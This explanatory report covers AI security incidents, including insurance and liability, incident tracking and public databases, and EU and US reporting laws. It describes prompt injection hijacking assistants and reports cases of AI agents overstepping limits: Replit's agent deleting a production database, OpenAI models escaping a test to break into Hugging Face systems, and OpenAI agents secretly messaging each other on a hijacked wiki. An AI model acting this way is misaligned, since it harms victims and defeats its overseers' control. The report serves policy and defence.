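A victim might first ask its AI supplier to pay. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. Under such a cap, a wholesaler that pays €50,000 a year for its AI assistant and loses €1 million would recover at most 5% of its loss from the supplier.

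The supplier also has to be at fault. Many AI breaches start with a cloud setting or a plug-in that the customer chose. After a prompt injection, the supplier can argue that no model resists every such attack and that the customer gave the assistant too many permissions.

Some suppliers offer more protection than the standard contract. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an insured product warranty from the insurance agency Armilla, and cover from the reinsurer Munich Re for performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers. Munich Re's product is mainly for models whose accuracy declines over time, so it may not help a customer whose assistant was hijacked.

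### What one cyber policy covers

In *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the law firm Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks for now.

One publicly available insurance policy, which Coalition (2026) arranged for Barton-upon-Humber Town Council in England, ran from June 2025 to June 2026. It cost £177 plus tax and had an overall limit of £250,000, with a further £250,000 for the costs of responding to a breach. An amendment adds "AI security events" to the security failures covered and mentions prompt injection by name. The event must have one of several listed results, such as damaged data or access that the council didn't authorise. Theft or disclosure of personal data through such an event also counts as a data breach.

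If hidden text made the council's assistant send residents' records to a stranger, this policy would very probably pay. Under an ordinary cyber policy, the insurer might argue that nobody had gained unauthorised access, because the assistant used its own account. Cover can depend on questions like this, according to Leung and colleagues.

The policy still leaves much of a loss with the council:

- The limit for funds transfer fraud is £62,500. If a hijacked assistant paid a fraudster £100,000 and the claim fell under this heading, the council would lose at least £37,500.
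- Cover for business interruption generally starts after eight hours, and cover for reputational harm after 14 days.
- Contractual liability is on the list of exclusions. If the council had promised a partner a fixed sum for every leaked record, it might have to pay that itself.
- The definition of a systems failure leaves out design failures in other companies' software. If an agent deleted a database without being attacked, as Replit's did, the insurer could try to rely on this.

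The council must also preserve its insurer's subrogation rights, which let the insurer pursue whoever caused a loss after it has paid the claim. A customer that signs away its claims against an AI supplier could therefore face a dispute with its own insurer.

Coalition has since added AI events to its base policy. Its amendment for the council didn't cap payouts for AI events below the policy's overall limit, but other insurers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a policy with $5 million of cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to check whether their policy treats a vendor's failure as "outsourced provider risk".

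### AI exclusions in other policies

Cyber insurers are adding AI to their policies, but other insurers are removing it. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the form's definition of generative AI, which includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses" and so would apply to practically every AI assistant.

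These exclusions matter most when an attack has physical consequences. Suppose someone hijacks a warehouse robot that runs on a generative model, and the robot injures a visitor. A cyber policy like the council's excludes bodily injury, and a general liability policy with CG 40 47 excludes injuries arising from generative AI. The warehouse's owner could have both policies and still have to compensate the visitor out of its own funds.

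The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Big I's version adds "by any person or entity". Read literally, this includes an attacker's use of AI, so directors sued by shareholders over a deepfake fraud could lose their cover even if the company used no AI.

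How widely insurers use the ISO exclusions is unclear. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer who handles insurance disputes had seen more insurers apply to use them, but a Verisk executive who helped write them didn't know how many had adopted them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover and would benefit if insurers adopted the exclusions, predicted that 95% would do so immediately.

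Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers explicitly covered just over half of the combinations on which they had taken a visible position, excluded a fifth and left the rest ambiguous. The share explicitly covered is an upper bound, because the researchers accepted marketing descriptions as evidence of cover and did not check how insurers handled claims. No product explicitly covered shadow AI, although 43% of the organisations in IBM's study had an incident involving it.

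They also found no product that covers the combined losses if a failure at one model provider hits many insured companies at once. An insurer can absorb a $5 million loss at one client, but it relies on its other clients not having the same loss in the same week. Thousands of clients might have that loss together if they use the same model.

### How a loss might be divided

Suppose hidden text in an email makes a wholesaler's assistant pay a false invoice and send customer records to a criminal. The total loss is €1 million. The wholesaler's policy pays up to €60,000 for fraudulent payments and covers lost orders after the first two weeks. (All the figures are invented, and small deductibles are left out.)

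| Loss | Amount | Insurer pays | Wholesaler bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice | €300,000 | €60,000 | €240,000 | – |
| Investigators, lawyers and notices | €200,000 | €200,000 | – | – |
| Lost orders | €400,000 | €250,000 | €150,000 | – |
| Fraud using the stolen records | €100,000 | – | – | €100,000 |
| Total | €1,000,000 | €510,000 | €390,000 | €100,000 |

If the supplier was at fault and its liability was capped at €50,000, its payment would only slightly reduce the others' shares of the loss. An estimate based on Ponemon's four activities would probably put the loss at €600,000, leaving out the false invoice and the customers' losses.

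Customers could claim their €100,000 from the wholesaler, whose insurance policy might then cover it. But they would have to show that the criminals got their details from this theft. Many people's details have leaked more than once, and the wholesaler may not know exactly which records the assistant sent.

### AI risks in annual filings

Shareholders of a listed company ultimately bear any losses it can't recover. American companies warn them about material risks, those that could matter to an investor's decision, in an annual report called Form 10-K. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies listing AI among these risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings up to mid-August 2025. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives an updated figure of 83% for 2025. The companies most likely to list AI risks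 were in industries leading AI adoption, such as finance, healthcare and IT, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025).

Carrier Management (2025) reports that 20% of companies in one study listed cybersecurity risks from AI in 2025, while 38% listed risks to their reputation. In the same study, 72% listed AI as a risk of some kind, so most of those companies did not list cybersecurity.

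A listed risk is something that might happen, with no probability or amount attached. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later accuse them of hiding one, so they have more reason to include a warning than to leave it out. The jump from 12% to 83% is therefore weak evidence of how many companies had an AI incident, and a company that lists cybersecurity risks from AI may never have had one. Separate rules govern the disclosure of a particular incident. The Conference Board also counts robotics and other automation as AI.

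A shareholder who wants to know how a company would cope with an attack on its AI would learn more from its insurance limits and supplier contracts, but companies seldom publish either.

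## How are incidents tracked, inside organisations and in public?

Many organisations can't count the attacks on their AI systems because they lack a full list of those systems or a record of what the systems did. Roughly half have a process for handling AI incidents, and most have never rehearsed one. Public databases don't supply the missing counts, because they mostly collect what journalists and security researchers publish.

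### What a firm needs

The insurer whose claims assistant sent 4,000 customer files to a stranger needs four things to track that theft properly. An inventory of AI systems lists the assistant, the model it runs on and the accounts it uses. Logs show what the assistant read and did. A category for AI in the security team's incident records lets someone find the case a year later among hundreds of lost laptops and phishing emails. A named owner decides whether to switch the assistant off and makes sure somebody fixes it.

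A firm can't track incidents in AI systems it doesn't know about, so it first needs an inventory of the systems in use. It can start one from purchase records, software accounts and network traffic to AI providers, but it will still miss chatbots that employees use on personal phones.

### Can firms see their own AI?

Survey questions tend to be about "visibility" rather than inventories, and the answers vary widely. Help Net Security's *Companies built AI into core systems* reports that only 5% of the organisations in Check Point's survey had visibility into the AI tools and services in their environments. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) cites research by the software company Optro in which a quarter had comprehensive visibility into how employees used AI. The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking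 things and organisations know it* (2026), a survey of more than 800 decision-makers whose organisations all run AI agents. Two-thirds lacked full visibility into their agents, so at most a third had it.

More firms claim full visibility in one survey than claim any visibility in another. This is probably partly because firms usually deploy their agents on purpose, while Check Point's question also covered tools that staff may be using in secret. The questions' wording matters too, and each survey has a backer that sells products to firms with poor visibility. All three figures may still be too high, because a firm can't count the tools it hasn't found.

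An executive at Rubrik, a security company that supported the Economist Enterprise survey, overstated the results by saying that two-thirds of organisations "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago". A firm with complete records for nine of its ten agents lacks full visibility, but it could still say what most of them did.

### Logs

BlackFog, a cybersecurity company, commissioned Sapio Research to ask 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees what records they could produce of data sent to AI tools. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that 62% could identify the users or departments sending the data, but only 48% could produce records of the types of data sent.

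At least 14% could therefore tell who had sent data but not what kind. Such a firm can question the employee, but its own records don't show whether customers' details were included, or whom to warn if they were. The survey has less information about attacks on agents, which can move data without any employee sending it, but 56% of respondents said that autonomous agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls.

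Gaps like these help to explain why 31% of HiddenLayer's respondents did not know whether they had had an AI breach. The share that couldn't be sure is probably larger. If the firms in the two surveys are alike, 52% of HiddenLayer's respondents also lacked records of what data had left through AI tools, so at least 21% of all respondents answered yes or no without such records. Some will have had other evidence, but a "no" from a firm without logs may mean only that nobody noticed a breach.

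### Incident processes

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells certification, surveyed 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026 and published the results in October. Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents, and 41% of those in Japan, had a process for managing AI incidents. BSI's 2025 research found that 29% had such a process and 32% had one for logging problems with AI tools. If BSI asked comparable people the same question in both years, the share with an incident process rose by 18 percentage points. That rise is plausible because the share with an AI governance programme also rose, from 24% to 38%.

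A German survey gives a much lower figure. The polling company Forsa questioned 505 firms with at least 20 employees in July 2026, on behalf of the TÜV association of inspection bodies and Germany's federal office for information security (also called BSI, but unrelated to the British one). According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet*, the firms answered as follows:

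- 11% had processes specifically for AI-related security incidents.
- 43% relied on their general IT security processes, without special rules for AI.
- 20% were working on AI-specific processes.
- 25% had no arrangements for such incidents.

Only 49% of the German firms used AI. Even if these included every firm with an AI-specific process, just 22% of AI users would have one.

The two surveys' results are closer than they seem. In the German survey, 54% of firms had either a general process or a special one, close to the 47% in the British institution's survey. A manager whose firm has an ordinary IT process could reasonably have told the British surveyors that it had a way to manage AI incidents. The British survey also focused mainly on AI failures such as false answers and inappropriate chatbot replies, so some of the processes reported may handle complaints rather than attacks.

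A general process can be adequate. The insurer's ordinary security team could suspend the assistant, search the email archive and notify customers. But if the team then files the theft under "data sent to wrong recipient", together with every misaddressed email, nobody will find it when a surveyor later asks how many AI incidents the insurer has had. Adding a second label alongside the ordinary category would solve this with very little effort.

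Organisations are less prepared than the number of processes suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* describes a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT security and audit staff. In the survey, 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident, and only 3% had mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step response instructions). Exercises on AI-enabled phishing would count, so at most 29% had rehearsed an attack on their own AI.

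### Who owns the problem?

HiddenLayer found that 73% of organisations had internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. Ownership appears almost settled in other surveys. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports that 98% of executives in an IBM survey said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf, according to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. In the AI Index survey, 5% of organisations had no function in charge of AI governance in 2025, down from 9% in 2024.

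These findings can all be true. A firm can have a director who answers for AI risk without having decided whether the claims department or the IT department must cut back the assistant's access to customer files, and HiddenLayer asked about controls of that kind. Stanford HAI reports that information security had the main responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organisations, and another function, such as risk and compliance or a dedicated AI governance role, had it at about 70%. So in most firms, the people who answer for AI probably work in a different department from those who keep the security records.

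Someone needs the authority to stop an AI system during an attack. When ISACA asked security and audit professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, 59% did not know, and only 21% said within half an hour.

### How firms rate their own response

In the AI Index survey, the share of firms rating their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. These ratings cover any harm from AI, whether or not an attacker was involved.

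The percentages also appear to come only from the 40 or so firms that had an incident, because they fit a group of that size. With so few firms, a ten-point drop is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The drop in the share of firms that called their response excellent or good, from 67% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, is more convincing because it is more than two standard errors.

That doesn't prove firms became worse at responding. The firms that had incidents differed between the two years, and some of those in the later year may have had harder cases or higher standards.

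### The public collections

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors check whether AI played enough of a part in the event. They link all the reports of one event to a single incident. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

The count for 2026 will probably be higher again. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that the database added 179 incident numbers between August and October, a pace of about 700 a year. Some of these may be for older incidents, because the editors also add events from earlier years.

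The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news articles in several languages and groups them into events. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and an average of 326 a month over the latest six months. It records nearly as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year.

Two other collections are closer to security practice. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, along with reports that document them in particular systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that also maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, started an incident-sharing initiative in 2024. Organisations can submit incidents in confidence, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to a restricted group of members. The initiative could collect cases that never reach the news, but outsiders can't see or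 count them.

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents and related systems, and draws on security advisories and researchers' publications as well as news.

| Collection | Main source | What qualifies | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, checked by editors | AI caused or nearly caused harm | Events | 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | News, collected automatically | An incident or hazard involving AI | Groups of news articles about an event | 326 incidents a month on average |
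| AVID | Submissions and published research | Evidence of a weakness in an AI system | Vulnerabilities and reports of them | Not comparable with incident counts |
| MITRE's sharing initiative | Confidential submissions from organisations | An incident at a real organisation | Incidents | Not public |
| Agent Incident Registry | Advisories, research, news and other databases | A source with a supporting quotation, and a mechanism specific to agents | Events, campaigns, advisories or vulnerabilities | 487 from 2022 to 2026 |

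Adding these totals together would count some incidents more than once. In the earlier example of one email assistant flaw used against forty customers, AVID would need only one vulnerability entry, while the registry might have one record for the flaw and another for the whole campaign. If three of the victims appeared in the news in different months, the OECD's monitor could show three events. Some collections also reuse each other's material. For example, the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new classifications to incidents from the AI Incident Database.

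### What news-based counts miss

A count based on news leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and those that the victim kept quiet. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding a breach report. News-based counts also leave out small losses. If a wholesaler's hijacked assistant pays a false invoice for €9,000, the wholesaler may tell its bank and insurer, but the news is unlikely to cover it. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and high-profile events, and that less accessible regions may be underrepresented.

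Public records must be missing many cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations in IBM's 2026 study had a breach of their own AI within a year, while the Agent Incident Registry has only 110 records of attacks or attempts in the wild, worldwide over nearly five years. The two sources don't cover quite the same things, since IBM's figure includes badly configured cloud services and one registry record can stand for a campaign with many victims.

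The news-based collections also include many incidents unrelated to attacks on an organisation's AI. Stanford HAI describes three examples from 2025: criminals used deepfakes of a Chinese actor in romance scams, others built fake shopping websites with AI, and the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts after an update relaxed its filters. The first two are AI-enabled attacks, and the third is mainly a failure of the company's own controls. A rise from 233 to 362 incidents could therefore happen without any increase in attacks on companies' AI.

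Stanford HAI points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both show a sharp rise in reported incidents. Both depend heavily on the press, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both counts will go up even if incidents are no more common.

### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records by searching 17 types of source, including vulnerability advisories, company and researcher disclosures, court records, press reports and existing incident databases. A curator then compared exact identifiers, shared sources, dates and titles to identify candidates that described the same event, and merged 115 duplicates to leave 487 records. Nearly a fifth of the candidates were duplicates, which suggests how much counting raw reports can overstate the number of incidents.

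Each record needed a source the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. They also excluded deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output, and attempts to make a chatbot say forbidden things without a concrete failure of a security or safety control. The resulting collection focuses much more closely on AI security than a general news collection does, though it also includes accidents and 44 records of robots and other machines that act autonomously without generative AI.

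The registry's most useful feature is that it records separately how an event became public and whether a real party suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
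| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Of the records, 285 are disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of these involved actual harm. In one, researchers found 11,908 working login credentials, and the companies affected had to cancel or replace keys. In another, code from a demonstration ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

A headline about "487 AI agent incidents" would be misleading, because 303 of the records document no harm. In nearly half of the 184 that do, there was no attacker. At most 97 records, a fifth of the catalogue, could meet the definition of an AI security incident that Bieringer and colleagues use.

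The figure for disclosures and demonstrations is low largely because researchers try to report a weakness before anyone exploits it. It could be low even if criminals often exploit these weaknesses later, because the registry can record their campaigns separately and still count the original disclosures as harmless. Some people may also have suffered harm that no source mentions.

The registry's method has weaknesses. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so nobody knows how often two people labelling independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

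### Why it can't give failure rates

Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues reject any reading of this figure as the share of agent failures that hurt someone, or as a measure of how often agents are dangerous.

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they carried out. 81 harmful events would be one in about 12,000 if agents had completed a million tasks, but one in about 12 million if they had completed a billion. The registry contains neither the number of agents nor the number of tasks, and it rarely includes cases where an agent worked properly or a control stopped an attack. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the agent's controls performed.

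The 24% share also depends on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Without that site, the share would be 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. If a single researcher published less, agents could therefore look more harmful even if they had not changed.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but these records can't show that it does. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which have the least autonomy, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. When the researchers gave every level of autonomy the same mix of record types, using the full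 catalogue, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

The registry can reveal kinds of failure that firms forget to test for. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which involve an attacker who plants instructions in text that the agent reads. A company that tested only with InjecAgent could get a perfect score and still have an agent that deletes its production database unprompted, as Replit's reportedly did.

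## Which incidents must be reported by law, and to whom?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring companies to report attacks on their AI systems. Companies that use AI report mostly under older laws on personal data, cybersecurity and finance, which apply whether or not AI played a part. The EU's AI Act contains a reporting duty specific to AI systems, but it applies only to certain serious harms and will have no practical effect before December 2027. Developers of the most capable AI models already have separate reporting duties.

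### The main duties

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system develops it or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A wholesaler that buys an AI assistant is a deployer, and one that builds its own may be both provider and deployer.

The GDPR is the EU's data protection law. NIS2 is its cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy and healthcare, and DORA is the equivalent for financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software. CIRCIA is a 2022 American law on critical infrastructure.

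| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider, after an alert from the deployer if the deployer notices first | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
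| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority | In force |
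| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | Organisations in the sectors covered | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | In force through national laws |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major IT incident | Financial firms | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it; later reports follow | In force |
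| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | National cyber response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K | Material cyber incident | Listed companies | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days after deciding that it is material | In force |
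| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Most larger organisations in 16 sectors | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Not in force; final rule under White House review |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
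| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | Large developers of frontier models | State government | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### What is a serious incident?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help to run a power grid. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

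- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's list of harms but sets a higher bar, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it fairly narrowly. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, essential records are lost and nobody can reliably restore them. If an AI agent deleted a power company's essential records, that would therefore be a serious incident only if the company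 had no backup.

The definition doesn't fit stolen money well. Under the draft, harm to property depends mainly on whether the property can still serve its purpose, with a suggested threshold of damage above 5% of the purchase price. Those tests suit a broken machine better than money lost when a hijacked assistant pays a false invoice.

It is also unclear whether every attack qualifies. The draft covers indirect causes, such as a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but only when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A provider could argue that prompt injection, in which a stranger hides text for the system to read, is neither intended use nor foreseeable misuse. That argument would be weak, because any provider should foresee prompt injection by now, but the final guidance should settle the question.

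The deployer will often notice an incident first. Under the draft, it has 24 hours to inform the provider and must then inform the authorities as well. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. The draft's examples include software updates and changes to log files, so a provider that wants to patch a hijacked system quickly has a reason to report the incident quickly.

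### When does Article 73 apply?

Sources give different start dates for this reporting duty. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

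Both dates have some basis, but in practice the central bank's dates are the right ones. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 73 is in another chapter, so on paper it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply there are no high-risk systems to report on.

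Many systems will be exempt from the duty even then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect only if somebody substantially modifies it. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, a system's market date is the date the first unit of that model went on the market. A provider could therefore launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without having to report serious incidents. But AI products rarely stay the same for years, and there will probably be disputes about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

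The Commission's guidance is still a draft, dated September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that no final version had appeared when the Omnibus became law. By then, only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified the Commission of a contact point for their AI authorities. Spain's AI supervisor has written its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

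### Compromises that nobody has to report

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the memory of a company's recruitment system, and can then read applications and change candidates' rankings. The security team finds the instruction three weeks later and sees no sign that the attacker changed anything. Although the system is high-risk, neither the company nor the provider has to report the attack under Article 73 unless it led to one of the four harms. The provider's other customers may not be told about the attack, even if their systems contain the same instruction.

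The company might have to report under the GDPR, because the attacker could read applicants' data. That report would go to the data protection authority, which is not responsible for warning other users of the software. If the compromised system scheduled repairs to water pipes and held no personal data, the GDPR would not require a report either. The water company might still have to report under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. NIS2 covers potential as well as actual disruption.

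The European Commission defends the high threshold on the grounds that a lower one would send authorities reports that call for no action. This concern is reasonable, since nobody would benefit if a company whose filter stops fifty malicious emails a month had to write fifty reports. But the draft's first stated objective is an early warning system, and a compromise is often the only warning before the harm. A duty to report successful takeovers of high-risk systems, but not blocked attempts, would probably add few reports, and some of those would be among the most useful.

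*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft has another gap. It assumes one system and one occurrence, while some serious harms come from several systems reacting to each other. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading systems interacting in this way wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the value of shares within minutes. A hijacked assistant could likewise pass bad instructions to other companies' assistants, and each provider might see only a minor fault in its own system.

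### Developers of general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
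- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The five-day deadline applies to a compromise even if it has caused none of the harms in Article 73, so the same Act contains the kind of trigger that Article 73 lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), providers that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and to give customers a clear way to report them.

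A recent case involving OpenAI shows where this duty is uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and passed messages to each other there in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. No one had shown any measurable harm, so it isn't obvious which deadline applied. A provider also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and outside researchers had found this one.

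In the other case, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers it reportable but warns that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and links the reporting duty to market access. The model chiefly responsible was never released. If the Act doesn't cover such incidents for that reason, a break-in by an unreleased model may go unreported even though it harms the victim just as much.

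In July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California followed in January 2026 with SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers must report theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the threshold for reporting attacks is much higher than the European code's. The other critical safety incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

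### How long must organisations keep logs?

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The Omnibus postponed this part of the Act, so the six-month minimum won't apply to anyone until December 2027.

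Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to investigate a slow compromise. Suppose the hidden instruction entered the recruitment system on 10 January and made it send one application a day to a stranger, and the company didn't notice until 20 September. If the company kept logs for six months, its oldest log would date from 20 March. It could trace the later thefts, but it would have lost the record of about 70 earlier ones and the text of the hidden instruction.

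The average costs in IBM's 2026 study give a rough idea of how often a company could lose the earliest logs of a breach. The averages for quick and slow breaches fit the overall average only if about half of the breaches took more than 200 days to contain, which is longer than six months. A company can stop deleting logs once it discovers a breach, so it would probably lose the earliest ones in fewer than half of cases, but still in many.

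A company can also comply with the Act without keeping the most useful evidence, which is the full text that a model read. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require that text. A company also has a legal reason to delete conversations early, because they often contain personal data, which organisations should keep no longer than necessary under the GDPR.

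Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that the proposed US CIRCIA rule would require organisations to keep records of a reported incident for two years. This would preserve evidence for investigators after a report, but not logs that the organisation deleted before it knew about the attack.

### The European insurer

How would these laws apply to the insurer whose claims assistant sent 4,000 customer files to a stranger?

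The GDPR clearly applies. Callers are already using the stolen details, so the insurer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach and warn the affected customers without undue delay. The 40 days before it discovered the theft don't count toward the 72 hours. That period may not start with one odd complaint, but it probably starts once several customers have described the same thing and the insurer has checked that the callers' details match its files.

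The insurer can report the breach without knowing that the assistant caused it. It can give the authority an approximate number of people affected and send further details later. But it may not know in time which customers to warn. If it reports before it has found the hidden instruction, the authority may record a leak of claims files without any mention of AI.

DORA very probably applies too. An incident that affects critical services is major if someone gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to a loss of data. Whether access through the assistant's own account was unauthorised is disputable, as it is with cyber insurance. But such an incident is also major if it crosses any two of several other thresholds, including loss of data, repeated complaints from customers and costs above €100,000. This theft probably crosses all three. Once the insurer classifies the incident as major,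 it has four hours to tell its financial supervisor.

NIS2 does not apply, because insurers are not among its sectors. A hospital with the same assistant would have to report if the theft could severely disrupt its services or do considerable damage to patients.

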